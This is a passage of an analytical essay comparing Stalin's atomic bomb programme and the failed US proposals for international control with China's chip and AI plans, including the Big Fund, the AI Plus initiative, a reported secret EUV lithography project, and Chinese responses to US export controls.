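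Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The Chelyabinsk reactor followed in June 1948 but then had a long shutdown. Enrichment went so badly that the country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The scientists tested a plutonium bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, with a yield of about 20 kilotons.

The bomb was largely a copy of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They still had to check every part of it, since Fuchs might have been wrong or lying. They also had help from the Smyth Report, an official history of the American project, which the US government published on 12 August 1945, eight days before the decree. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000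 copies.

### Bohr and Stimson

Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating over its control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Bohr wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but had no detailed plan for inspection or for disposing of weapons. At first, he would have asked Stalin only to begin talks.

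Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression. In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park and turned the idea down. Churchill later sent Washington a copy of the record of their conversation in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. It states that the suggestion of informing the world with a view to an international agreement "is not accepted" and that the matter was to remain of the utmost secrecy. By the time of the Hyde Park meeting, Moscow had had the MAUD report for almost three years.

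Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came to favour approaching the Soviet Union a year later. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam on 21 July, now in a US State Department collection, he had still doubted that any system of control would be safe until Russia put into effect the liberties in its constitution. By 11 September he had dropped this condition because he thought that demanding internal change would only cause resentment.

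In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recommended that the United States make a direct proposal to Moscow after talks with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would lock up its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. The three countries might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson thought Moscow would take this proposal seriously from Washington but not from a conference of many nations.

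Stimson admitted that the United States would be gambling on Soviet good faith and might help Moscow get a bomb a little sooner. He was more afraid that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust and speed up Soviet work. He had seen evidence that this work might already have begun, and Stalin had issued the decree for the crash programme 22 days before Stimson wrote.

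Stimson proposed asking Stalin to halt the programme he had just ordered. The United States would have halted its own programme too, a step that later plans postponed. The proposal's weakness was that Stimson did not explain how any of the three countries would know that the others had stopped.

Truman asked for his cabinet's opinions after a meeting on 21 September. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson completely. But Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, never put Stimson's proposal to Moscow. They preferred to work through the United Nations, as the scientific administrator Vannevar Bush had suggested. According to the US Energy Department's OSTI, Byrnes particularly liked that this let them put off dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance.

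### The Moscow conference and the Baruch Plan

Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would give him leverage over the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he became more cooperative when he found that it did not. He took a plan for a United Nations commission to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow in December 1945. After an exchange about the agenda, Harriman told Molotov that Byrnes did not object to moving atomic energy from first place to last (*The American Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the People’s Commissar*). This suited Stalin's policy of appearing unimpressed by the bomb.

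The ministers agreed that the commission would propose ways to exchange basic scientific information, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and set up inspections. Each stage had to succeed before the next began, according to Time's *international safety in a package*. Byrnes had annoyed Truman by leaving this requirement out of his first draft, and had to put it back.

On 23 December Byrnes also accepted a Soviet amendment making the commission report to the Security Council, as the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) records. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and agreeing to the commission only required Stalin to send a delegate, so his agreement is weak evidence that he was open to control. Holloway describes the conference as little more than scheduling.

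Byrnes then needed an American plan for the commission to consider. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced one in March 1946, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, because the committee did not trust inspectors alone to catch governments misusing their own plants. Countries could keep ordinary power stations, which would use fuel supplied by the authority and supposedly made useless for weapons by scientists. Treating fuel this way does not work, and other scientists criticised the idea at the time.

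The plan would have required Moscow to hand over the mines it was desperately trying to find, together with any plants it built. The United States would go on making bombs until the authority existed, then transfer its bombs and factories in phases. To limit the damage if the arrangement broke down, the consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants among countries so that none would be left far behind. In the invented example of a distrusted offer, this is like reducing the loss from a broken promise from 50 to 20. The state would need somewhat less trust to accept, but still a great deal.

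Moscow never received the Acheson-Lilienthal report as an American proposal, although it leaked to the press. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present a plan, and Baruch changed it. The report had deliberately left out penalties and the Security Council veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Under his plan, the United States would destroy its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

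Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets at the start, while the United States could stop the process at almost any stage and still have its bombs.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all of them within three months of a treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Like Baruch's plan, the proposal required the other side to act first. The United States would have given up its atomic advantage in return for a Soviet promise that it had little means of checking.

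Historians generally regard Gromyko's plan as propaganda that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept, but the Soviet position shifted during the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway's Wilson Center essay based on Stalin's files, describes how the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn complained to Molotov and Beria in October that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet terms, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later. The new bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so it is unclear how much they could have done against Soviet wishes.

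That month the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to see Stalin about atomic control. Dekanozov, the deputy foreign minister who received him, replied that Stalin was on holiday (Dekanozov 1946). At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI's *international control*, the Soviet delegation said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan effectively had no chance of adoption, because the Soviet Union was ready to veto it in the Security Council.

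| Date | Approach | Did Washington put it to Moscow? | The Soviet project at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1944 | Bohr's proposal | No | A small research project |
| September 1945 | Stimson's memorandum | No | Three weeks after the decree |
| December 1945 | A UN commission | Yes, and Moscow agreed | Four months after the decree |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Only in Baruch's version | The weapons laboratory was about to open |
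| June 1946 | Baruch Plan | Yes | Six months before the first reactor started |

### Whether an offer would have stopped him

The United States had made no offer of joint control when Stalin signed the decree in August 1945. Baruch's terms came ten months later, so they cannot have caused Stalin's decision. The claim that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever Washington offered may well be correct, but it is an inference from his motives and later conduct, because he had no offer to refuse when he signed.

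Of the four tests, persistence at high cost gives the best evidence for the inference. Stalin accepted the expense at the start, when stopping would have saved nearly all of it and the country had ruined cities to rebuild. He also had few colleagues whom an offer might have won over. Kapitsa complained to him in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, but he was criticising how the project was managed. Some scientists declined to join the project, but arguing publicly against it would have been dangerous.

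We can infer less from Stalin's rejection of substitutes. Nobody offered him the mutual halt that Stimson had proposed. The only detailed plan Washington put to him was Baruch's, under which he would have had to open his country to a survey while the United States went on making bombs. A leader who would have welcomed reliable joint control could still have rejected those terms.

The last test is whether Soviet conduct changed with the terms on offer, but the Americans never improved their terms enough to find out. Neither Soviet nor American work slowed while the diplomats talked. Stalin did respond when the threat grew. After Hiroshima, he turned one laboratory's work into a crash programme. He responded similarly over the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with it in the summer of 1949, but Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test,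 did nothing. Within weeks of Truman's announcement in early 1950 that the United States would build one, Stalin had signed two decrees to do the same. American conduct could therefore speed up Soviet work, but whether it could also have slowed it is unknown.

Holloway's Wilson Center essay quotes Gromyko, who said forty years after the negotiations that he had no doubt Stalin would have gone on building his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first remark suggests that Stalin's commitment was unconditional, but the second gives distrust as a reason for it. If that was why Stalin refused, he might have responded differently had Truman been willing to give up his bombs.

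When Holloway began his book, he told the Nuclear Museum, "I was very much of the Niels Bohr view", but he later changed his mind. "Stalin, I think would have wanted his own bomb," he said. He finds it very hard to imagine Stalin seeing the weapon as a common threat that called for cooperation. According to The New York Review of Books, he argues in the book that Stalin would have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had kept the veto.

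Holloway does think that telling Stalin earlier might have reduced "some of the poisonous legacy of the bomb" in relations between the two countries. Little would have been lost, since Stalin would have heard only what he already knew. Holloway is not sure it would have helped, because Stalin might have taken the news as a threat. Still, he thinks Truman should have followed his committee's advice at Potsdam. He points out that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for them.

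Martin Sherwin gave American choices more weight. In *A World Destroyed* (1975) he traced the policy of secrecy to Roosevelt, who had decided well before Hiroshima to keep the bomb an Anglo-American monopoly, partly for its value in dealing with Moscow after the war. On this view, much of the damage came before Baruch or even Truman had a say. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whose work Zaidi and Dafoe cite, also judge that Truman was more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union when he took office than Roosevelt had been at the end of his presidency. Soviet espionage strengthens Sherwin's argument in one respect, because Stalin knew from it that his allies were building the bomb and hiding it from him.

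Sherwin is more persuasive on how the distrust arose than on whether removing it would have stopped the programme. Stalin had reasons to want a bomb apart from Roosevelt's secrecy, including the war he expected a generation later. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make international control fail. These include growing mistrust since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world and the difficulty of opening military sites to inspectors without weakening a country's security.

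American politics further limited what Washington could offer. Early American disarmament was the offer most likely to interest Stalin, but Washington considered it unacceptable. Truman had chosen Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Byrnes had run into trouble with senators merely for agreeing in Moscow to the commission. Stalin was probably committed to the bomb regardless of any offer an American president could have delivered, partly through his own doing and partly because Washington could offer so little.

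## What China's AI and chip plans commit it to

Since 2014, China's leaders have published a series of plans for chips and AI, most of them in the name of the State Council, the country's cabinet. A typical plan mixes instructions to officials with forecasts and hopes, and only a few passages have funding attached. No Chinese document on AI resembles the Soviet decree of 20 August 1945, which put a single committee in charge of developing the atomic bomb.

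China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Its drafters labelled each numerical target "binding" or "anticipatory". The government holds its officials to binding targets, while anticipatory targets are results it expects and encourages but leaves largely to companies.

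The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, available in full in EUCLERA's translation, sets binding targets for grain, energy and carbon emissions, but its three innovation targets are anticipatory. One is for China's spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, which would raise it by at least 40 per cent over the five years. Spending grew by 9.1 per cent in 2025, so China could meet the target even if growth slowed. The target also covers every field of research, so it gives little information about AI.

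### Chips, from the 2014 outline to the third fund

China made its first transistor in a state laboratory in 1956 and its first integrated circuit (chip) in 1965. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) describes how planners followed the Soviet model until 1990, with self-reliance as one of their aims. They then encouraged joint ventures with foreign companies, with limited success. Chinese chip companies grew after 2002 with the help of a huge home market, but by one estimate foreign firms still supplied about 90 per cent of the chips used in China when VerWey was writing.

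The current effort began on 24 June 2014, when the State Council published an outline for developing the chip industry. China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014) reported that day that the outline ordered the creation of a leading group, which is a committee of senior officials who coordinate the ministries, and a special investment fund. The government went on to create both.

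The outline's targets, which appear in English in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025), become vaguer for later dates. Chinese factories were to be mass-producing chips at the 32/28-nanometre generation by 2015 and at 16/14 nanometres by 2020. Sales were to exceed 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then grow by more than 20 per cent a year. For 2030, the State Council wanted the main parts of the industry to reach an "international advanced level" and several companies to be among the world's best, but it set no target for chip generation, sales or market share.

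SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in small volumes in late 2019, so the 2020 manufacturing target in the State Council's 2014 outline was plausible. The outline also called for Chinese equipment and materials to enter international procurement by 2020, meaning that foreign chipmakers would buy them. The State Council was planning an industry that could supply itself and also trade with other countries.

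Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in May 2015, extended this approach to ten industries. Information technology, including chips, came first. The State Council wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. A technical roadmap from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) opens with integrated circuits and the equipment for making them. The academy is an honorary society under the State Council, so its roadmap was expert guidance and had no budget. Chinese officials largely stopped using the plan's name in 2018, after American complaints about it, but they kept funding the chip industry.

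Most of the money that outsiders can trace went through the fund from the 2014 outline, usually called the Big Fund. The government first planned to raise 120 billion yuan, according to DIGITIMES. It raised 138.7 billion in 2014, another 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The total is about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion at the exchange rates Fortune used.

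The fund buys shares in chip companies. Its past recipients include the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC, as Daily Sabah reports. The third round has 19 shareholders. The Finance Ministry holds 17.4 per cent and an arm of the China Development Bank 10.5 per cent, according to TechNode (2024). Those stakes come to about 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. Five big state banks hold around 6 per cent each. Taxpayers therefore fund only a modest part of the round directly, though the party leadership also has a great deal of influence over the banks. These totals are capital raised for investment, so they don't measure how much the companies have received or how much of it produced anything.

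Some of the money was wasted. Fortune describes the results of the earlier efforts as mixed, with notable failures and corruption scandals. In 2019, VerWey thought the plans since 2014 were the most ambitious and best funded so far, but still expected them to fall short of a commercially viable industry making advanced chips in competitive volumes. By 2024 the leadership had seen the disappointing results and responded by raising its largest round of funding yet, which is better evidence of commitment than any of the targets.

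The 2026 Five-Year Plan has the strongest language on chips and the fewest numbers. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key technologies, and lists integrated circuits first, ahead of machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It calls for refining older manufacturing processes, improving advanced ones, speeding up work on equipment and materials, and developing high-performance processors and high-density memory. The plan gives no deadline or funding amount for any of these tasks.

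Chinese ministries and provinces usually follow a national plan with more detailed ones, which may include the numbers. The government may also have become warier of publishing its targets, since a list of the chips China cannot yet make would help American officials decide what to restrict.

### AI, from the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set goals for three dates. The sums in the table are its targets for the size of the industries.

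| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

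These figures are closer to sales forecasts, though people sometimes quote them as if Beijing had promised to spend the money. Companies would have to earn most of it. One of the plan's basic principles is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing the technical approach and leading on product standards while the government handles planning, regulation and support. The American and European specialists who translated the plan called it an "aspirational document".

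Parts of the plan were still instructions. The State Council told universities to create AI degrees and open AI institutes in pilot institutions, and it ordered work on shared software platforms, public data sets and computing centres. The education ministry approved the first undergraduate AI programmes, at 35 universities, in 2019. The drafters admitted that China lacked original results in basic theory and lagged in high-end chips, among other things, so AI policy was already tied to chip policy five years before the American controls of 2022.

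Xi Jinping linked the two subjects again on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, with an expert lecture and a speech from Xi, but had held only one on AI before, in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted them to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an AI hardware and software system that China could control by itself.

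Xi named tax, government procurement and intellectual property as areas where policy could help, but he did not mention a sum of money. The summary of his remarks comes from state media, so it contains what the leadership wanted officials and the public to hear. ChinaTalk found little new in it, because China's approach to AI has been quite consistent since 2018.

Four months later, the State Council issued the AI Plus plan, formally titled *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It tells provincial governments and ministries to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The sentences that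 set these targets do not specify what the percentages are of, which gives officials wide latitude to declare the targets met.

AI Plus also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. It promises more fiscal support and "patient capital", meaning investors who can wait years for a return, but gives no amounts. Local officials carry out the plan. They already have budgets and usually want to show Beijing that they are following its lead, which can lead to quick adoption but also to many chatbots on municipal websites that nobody uses.

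The 2026 Five-Year Plan, China's main planning document, incorporates AI Plus. A chapter on computing calls for an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software, a national system for monitoring and allocating computing power, and cheaper access for small companies. The plan also calls for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" clusters. Its list of AI research topics includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", an important phrase in the debate about China's goals.

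Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. She and other outside observers found China's new five-year plan more confident. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since Washington and its partners restricted advanced chips, but that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades.

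### The whole-nation system

Chinese leaders call their way of organising such efforts *juguo tizhi*, or the whole-nation system. The state chooses a problem it considers vital and brings ministries, research institutes and factories together to solve it. The phrase recalls the Mao-era programmes that built the country's first nuclear weapons and satellites, when the government owned every organisation involved and could direct its work.

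Xi calls his version the "new" whole-nation system. It differs from the old one mainly in giving private companies and competition a large part. The methods named in the Five-Year Plan include "open competition for key projects", in which the government publishes a technical problem and lets any qualified team apply to solve it, and "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem at once. The drafters also want to try prizes and subsidies that the government pays only after a team has delivered, and to give leading companies more say over how they spend research money.

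The plan also promises better support for the first users of new domestic equipment, materials and software. This addresses a problem peculiar to chips. A Chinese machine can improve only if factories use it, but a factory that has tuned its production line around foreign machines risks expensive failures if it installs an untested Chinese one. In effect, the state takes on some of that risk.

The top body is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in March 2023. The same reorganisation took several functions away from the Ministry of Science and Technology and made the ministry responsible for the commission's office work. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and close associate of Xi, heads the commission. Because it belongs to the party's central leadership, the commission outranks the ministries and can settle their disputes over money and responsibilities.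 It publishes very little, so outsiders know much less about its decisions than about the State Council's plans.

The system is less unified than its name may suggest. The Five-Year Plan also promises that the market will play the "decisive role" in allocating resources, and it criticizes "vicious competition" in industries where local governments have presumably backed too many producers. VerWey cites earlier research on Chinese industrial policy that attributed disappointing results to corruption, capital going to state-owned companies that used it badly, and poor coordination between central and local government.

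### The EUV project in Shenzhen

The best-documented example of the system working at full capacity is a secret attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. ASML, the only company that sells these machines, has never sold one to a customer in China. ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off ultraviolet light, which extremely precise mirrors then focus.

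Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. It fills almost a whole factory floor. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, but the Chinese engineers failed to match that and made theirs much larger to get more power. By December the prototype was generating extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip.

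The Chinese government runs the project as part of the chip strategy that Ding oversees. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Some Huawei staff sleep at their workplaces during the week. The company keeps its teams apart so that few people know the full extent of the work.

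Much of the knowledge came from former ASML employees. In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts abroad much more aggressively. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and found former colleagues at his new workplace who were also using aliases. A separate group of about 100 recent graduates takes lithography machines apart and reassembles them while a camera over each desk records their work.

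The parts came from abroad as well, so a project meant to free China from foreign suppliers still depends on them for now. It salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The optics are the weakest area because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. A state institute in Changchun found a way to get the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

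The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later, because it requires a machine that can process wafers quickly and reliably with few faults. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, said China would have made meaningful progress once its light source was powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should be faster, since it knows that the method works and has ASML's machines to copy, but even in half the time it would not get there until 2034.

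Reuters relied on people who spoke anonymously about a classified project, and the Chinese government did not respond to its questions. Two people described the prototype and the 2028 target, and others confirmed particular details. The outline of the story is credible, especially since patent filings and recruitment advertisements support parts of it, but nobody outside the project has published a test of the machine. The Five-Year Plan that followed three months later calls for faster development of "key equipment" for chipmaking but sets no date.

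One of Reuters' sources said, "China wants the United States 100% kicked out of its supply chains." That is a much harder aim than the one in the 2014 outline, which hoped to sell equipment to foreign buyers. The timing makes it difficult to tell how much of the change came from within China. Reuters calls the prototype the culmination of a six-year effort, which puts the start around 2019. By then Washington had been pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales for about a year, and it added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019. The 2014 plans predate those measures, but the EUV project may well have been a response to them.

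The people involved compared their work to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Nobody has published the Chinese project's budget, so it is unclear whether it is a crash programme like Stalin's, but its secrecy, use of false names and direct line to the leadership suggest that it is a very high priority.

### What China wants the AI for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. American companies such as OpenAI openly aim for AGI and increasingly talk about superintelligence. Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government wants either, or mainly wants AI that is useful in factories, hospitals and offices.

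China's published plans emphasize the wide use of AI more than reaching human-level AI. Under AI Plus, the government measures success by how widely people use AI. In the plan's section on models, the State Council asks for better basic theory, more efficient training and stronger performance on complex tasks, but sets no goal of reaching human-level AI. A related manufacturing policy, translated by CSET at Georgetown University, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Australia, also treats AI Plus as a directive about adoption and a continuation of the 2017 plan.

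China has economic reasons to care about AI adoption. The Five-Year Plan describes weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population. The 2017 plan had already mentioned ageing. More capable machines could help with some of these problems, but factories can inspect batteries or schedule deliveries without superintelligence.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the researcher Selina Xu argued for this view in *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America* (New York Times, August 2025). They warned that Americans preoccupied with AGI could fall behind China, which they thought was much less concerned with surpassing human intelligence and more focused on using existing technology.

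William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET disagree. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they argue that embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, offers China a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) other than ever-larger language models, and they describe the city of Wuhan as a testing ground for it. If they are right, analysts who look only for a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI may miss China's work toward AGI. In that case it would also be wrong to treat applications and AGI as alternatives, because the robots and city systems would supply the experience from which a more general intelligence could develop.

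Several official Chinese texts refer to general or human-level AI. The State Council's 2017 research agenda included combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. The 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions pathways towards general AI, and its section on brain science separately mentions building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Xi Jinping also talked in 2025 about winning superiority in AI.

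Most of these phrases are less clear than they look in English. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a language model that writes letters and computer code. General-purpose models already exist, so an official could support "general AI" without thinking about machines that surpass people. In the Five-Year Plan, the phrase comes at the end of a list of research topics to explore, after AI agents and swarm intelligence. The plan uses stronger language for chips, calling for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", so an attentive official would see that Beijing considered chips more urgent.

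The companies state their goals much more plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. At Alibaba's conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure, more than the whole third round of the state chip fund.

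Wu has a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence, because Alibaba rents out computing power and superintelligence would need a great deal of it. Alibaba's spending would also make sense if he expected only heavy demand for chatbots and office software. Liang's statement is somewhat stronger evidence, because DeepSeek has concentrated on research and given its main models away, which is an odd strategy for a company that mainly wants to sell applications.

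Neither man speaks for the government. Chinese leaders know about DeepSeek, since Liang attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and with Xi the following month. But Xi's Politburo speech in April still emphasised applications, as did AI Plus, which came out in August. If the leadership had adopted Liang's goal, it had not told the ministries and provinces that would have to help.

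How a government distributes computing power is also a clue to its goals. A state racing to superintelligence would probably gather its best accelerators in one place, or give them to one or two laboratories, because training the most capable models takes so many chips at once. The Five-Year Plan spreads computing across regional hubs, connects them in a national network and encourages leasing to smaller firms. It calls only for feasibility studies of the largest clusters. This fits a policy of wide adoption, although a few hubs could later become the base for a more concentrated effort.

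The published record cannot rule out a secret superintelligence project, since China kept its EUV project secret for years. But China's leaders were open about wanting advanced domestic chips, and only the laboratory was secret. To hide a race to superintelligence, they would have to conceal the aim itself from most of the officials and companies whose chips, electricity and engineers they would need.

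### Domestic chips, competitive models and superintelligence

Chinese leaders are firmly committed to making chips at home. They set the aim in its current form in 2014, before Washington cut off the most important supplies, and have raised more money in each funding round despite waste and scandal. The EUV project suggests that they want the most advanced chips as well as a secure supply of ordinary ones. Their plans don't show whether the commitment is unconditional, because they record what the government chose, not what it might have accepted in exchange. An assured supply of foreign chips might have changed China's pace or which chips it tried to make first, but it is hard to imagine it persuading Beijing to close its chip industry.

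The commitment to competitive domestic AI models is also strong, but it comes as much from companies as from the state. Since 2017, the State Council has aimed for world-leading AI by 2030, and it has supported that goal with research money, training and computing. But *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND paper by Kyle Chan and colleagues, credits most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology firms. Those firms would keep building models even if the subsidies shrank, because they have customers and face competition. China also needs domestic models because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. A model can be competitive without being the best in the world, since a Chinese company can do good business with one that is a few months behind and much cheaper.

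The evidence that the Chinese state is committed to reaching superintelligence first is weak. None of these plans sets that target, and the closest official phrases are ambiguous instructions to explore. At least two important companies want to build human-level AI or something beyond it, and the government is helping them obtain the chips, engineers and electricity they would need. Beijing could therefore join a race to superintelligence fairly quickly if its leaders came to believe in it. There would be good reason to think it had joined if large numbers of scarce accelerators went to a single laboratory, or if AI researchers began working under false names, as the lithography engineers did.

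## How China has responded to export controls and to offers of chips

Washington has changed its terms for China several times since 2018, sometimes tightening them and sometimes easing them. It never did this for Stalin, so there are more Chinese responses to judge by than Soviet ones. Published rules and notices document the American export controls and most of the Chinese retaliation, but outsiders rely on anonymous sources in news reports for much of what Beijing did about the chips Washington offered.

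### ZTE, Huawei and the rules of 2022

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE had admitted selling American equipment to Iran illegally, and officials concluded that it had then lied to them about disciplining the employees involved. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it soon had to stop its main operations. President Trump lifted the ban that summer in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

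Beijing mostly bargained for ZTE's rescue. But in May Xi Jinping told a gathering of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He had already called reliance on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger in 2016, and ZTE's collapse gave him a clear example of that danger.

The restrictions on Huawei lasted longer. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019. China's Commerce Ministry quickly announced its own blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies, but did not put a company on it until 2023. In September 2020, wider rules cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. Huawei used stockpiled chips and then turned to SMIC. In August 2023 it released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC, five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation. Losing TSMC held Huawei back for years, but it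 gave SMIC a demanding customer that would otherwise have stayed with TSMC.

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from punishing particular companies to restricting the whole country. The new controls covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking tools (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A year later BIS changed the performance limits, which brought the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China under the controls. It also began requiring a licence to send controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to memory and more equipment, adding eight categories of controlled items and revising eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce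 Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American export controls in December 2022. In May 2023, after a security review, it told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. Neither step gave the United States much reason to ease the controls.

### Minerals

China's stronger response was to restrict exports of materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In the summer of 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and that autumn it tightened its rules on graphite. In December 2024, a day after Washington published the memory and equipment rule, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) calls the ban retaliation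 for the chip controls. It cites American government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony.

Some of China's mineral controls had causes other than US export controls. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The next round is easier to connect with export controls. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it, and ten days later Beijing broadened its rare earth restrictions.

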